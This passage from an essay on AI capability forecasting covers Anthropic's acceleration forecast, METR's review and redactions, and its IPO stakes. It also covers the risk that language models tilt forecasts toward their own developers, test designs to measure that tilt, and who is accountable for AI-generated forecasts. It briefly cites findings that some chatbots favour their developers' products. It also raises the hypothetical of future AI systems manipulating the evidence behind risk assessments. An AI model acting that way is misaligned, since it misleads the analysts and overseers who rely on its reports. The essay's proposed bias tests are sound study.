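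Companies have good reason to let expectations count, because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them and a company that waits for a clear trend may act too late. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that it had previously recognised a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

Outsiders can't check the basis of the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. According to Zinner, the redacted evidence included forecasts for future models. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details are commercially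 sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Anthropic could reduce the problem by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of its forecasts now and revealing the text once it is no longer sensitive.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, shortly after the listing, Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delay as a proactive step to meet a higher safety standard. The delay may have had nothing to do with the threshold, so it isn't good evidence of how much the forecast changed the company's behaviour.

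### When the forecaster has a stake in the answer

Anthropic had a financial interest in how investors saw its progress. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company planned to sell about 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before fees. Expectations of rapid progress might attract investors, but they might also invite regulation and commit the company to expensive safety work. Readers therefore can't tell from this conflict of interest which way the forecast might be biased.

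In its August risk report, Anthropic put its acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Zinner reports that METR, which had seen the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. When a result is this close, even a small bias in judgement could determine whether the company announces that it has met a threshold.

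Using a language model to forecast its own developer's progress adds another possible conflict of interest. Suppose an analyst asks Claude whether Anthropic will lead a benchmark in June, or asks ChatGPT the same about OpenAI. The developer may have trained the model to describe the company favourably, or to be modest about it. The training data may also contain many of the company's announcements. Any of this could affect the forecast, even if the developer didn't intend it.

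No published test appears to measure this bias in capability forecasts. The closest evidence comes from other tasks. *DarkBench* (2025), a benchmark of manipulative behaviour in chatbots, tested whether models favour their developers' products and found that some do. Model judges also tend to favour their own output. These findings make the bias plausible, but they don't show how much it would shift a forecast's probability.

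A simple test would ask two companies' models the same questions about both companies. Suppose their average forecasts are these:

| Forecaster | Company A reaches a target | Company B reaches a target |
|---|---|---|
| Company A's model | 70% | 50% |
| Company B's model | 60% | 55% |

Company A's model puts A ahead by 20 points and Company B's model puts A ahead by 5, so the models' combined tilt towards their own developers is 15 points. Any real lead that both forecasts reflect cancels out, as does either model's general optimism about AI. The result doesn't show which model is biased, or prove that either is, since each might have more information about its own developer. To find out, a tester would have to wait for outcomes and check whether each model's forecasts are too high for its own developer in particular.

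Testers can get a quicker answer by writing a fictional company history, with past benchmark scores and release dates, and giving it to a model under different company names in separate sessions. If the forecast rises when the history uses the name of the model's developer, the name caused the rise, although the model might still be using real knowledge of that company. Testers could reduce this problem by telling the model to use only the supplied history, but such instructions often fail.

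The stakes are higher when the forecast is about safety. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic warns that AI systems might one day do much of the research behind risk assessments and be able to manipulate the evidence. It recommends that, in that case, analysts consider carefully whether key evidence is suspect. A model's forecast of its successor's capabilities would deserve the same caution.

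Forecasters can also have ordinary financial conflicts of interest. The Straits Times reports that some customers of Mantic, a forecasting company, use its system when making trading decisions. A forecaster who holds a position in a prediction market could profit by publishing a forecast that moves the price. Publishers should therefore disclose any bets on the question and any ties to the companies in the forecast or to the developers of the models they used.

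### Four cases

If an analyst chooses a forecast of 30% herself and has a chatbot improve the writing in her essay, she answers for the number and for every sentence, including any in which the chatbot changed "30%" to "could plausibly". She also answers for any condition the chatbot dropped, because she could have compared the versions before publishing. If her employer ran the text through an editing tool after she approved it, the employer answers for the tool's changes. She should disclose the editing, but readers can treat the forecast as hers and judge it by her record.

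An analyst who publishes a forecasting system's 80% under her own name is responsible for the decision to rely on it, so she should be able to explain why the system suits this question and what she checked. She should also label the forecast as model-generated, since her own record doesn't show how accurate it is. The company that sells the system is accountable to her if it exaggerated the system's record or changed the model without telling her. If her employer expected her to approve hundreds of numbers a day, it shares responsibility for what she missed.

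Suppose a company's website automatically publishes 1,000 new forecasts a day, and nobody reads them first. The company answers for all of them, as Air Canada did for its chatbot. It can't explain each one in advance, but it can test the system before launch, monitor it, publish corrections and switch it off. De Neufville notes in Telling the Future (2026) that forecasting agents still sometimes misapply probability and can't read some web pages, so faults are likely. If each forecast has a 0.5% chance of a serious fault, an employee who checks 50 random forecasts a day has a 22% chance of finding a faulty one that day and an 83% chance within a week. In that week, the site will have published about 35 faulty forecasts. The company has to decide whether that is acceptable, and it should tell readers that nobody reviews the forecasts individually.

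Suppose a government department pays a firm to forecast what AI systems will be able to do by 2030, and the firm uses a model. This kind of work already exists; Mantic has worked for the British government, according to the Straits Times. The firm answers to the department for the quality of the work, including invented references and undisclosed use of AI. The department answers to the public if it publishes the report or bases a policy on it, and a refund from the firm doesn't undo that policy. The contract should require the firm to disclose how it used AI, keep the model's original forecasts and correct any errors. It should also name someone at the firm who will answer questions about the report for as long as the department relies on it.
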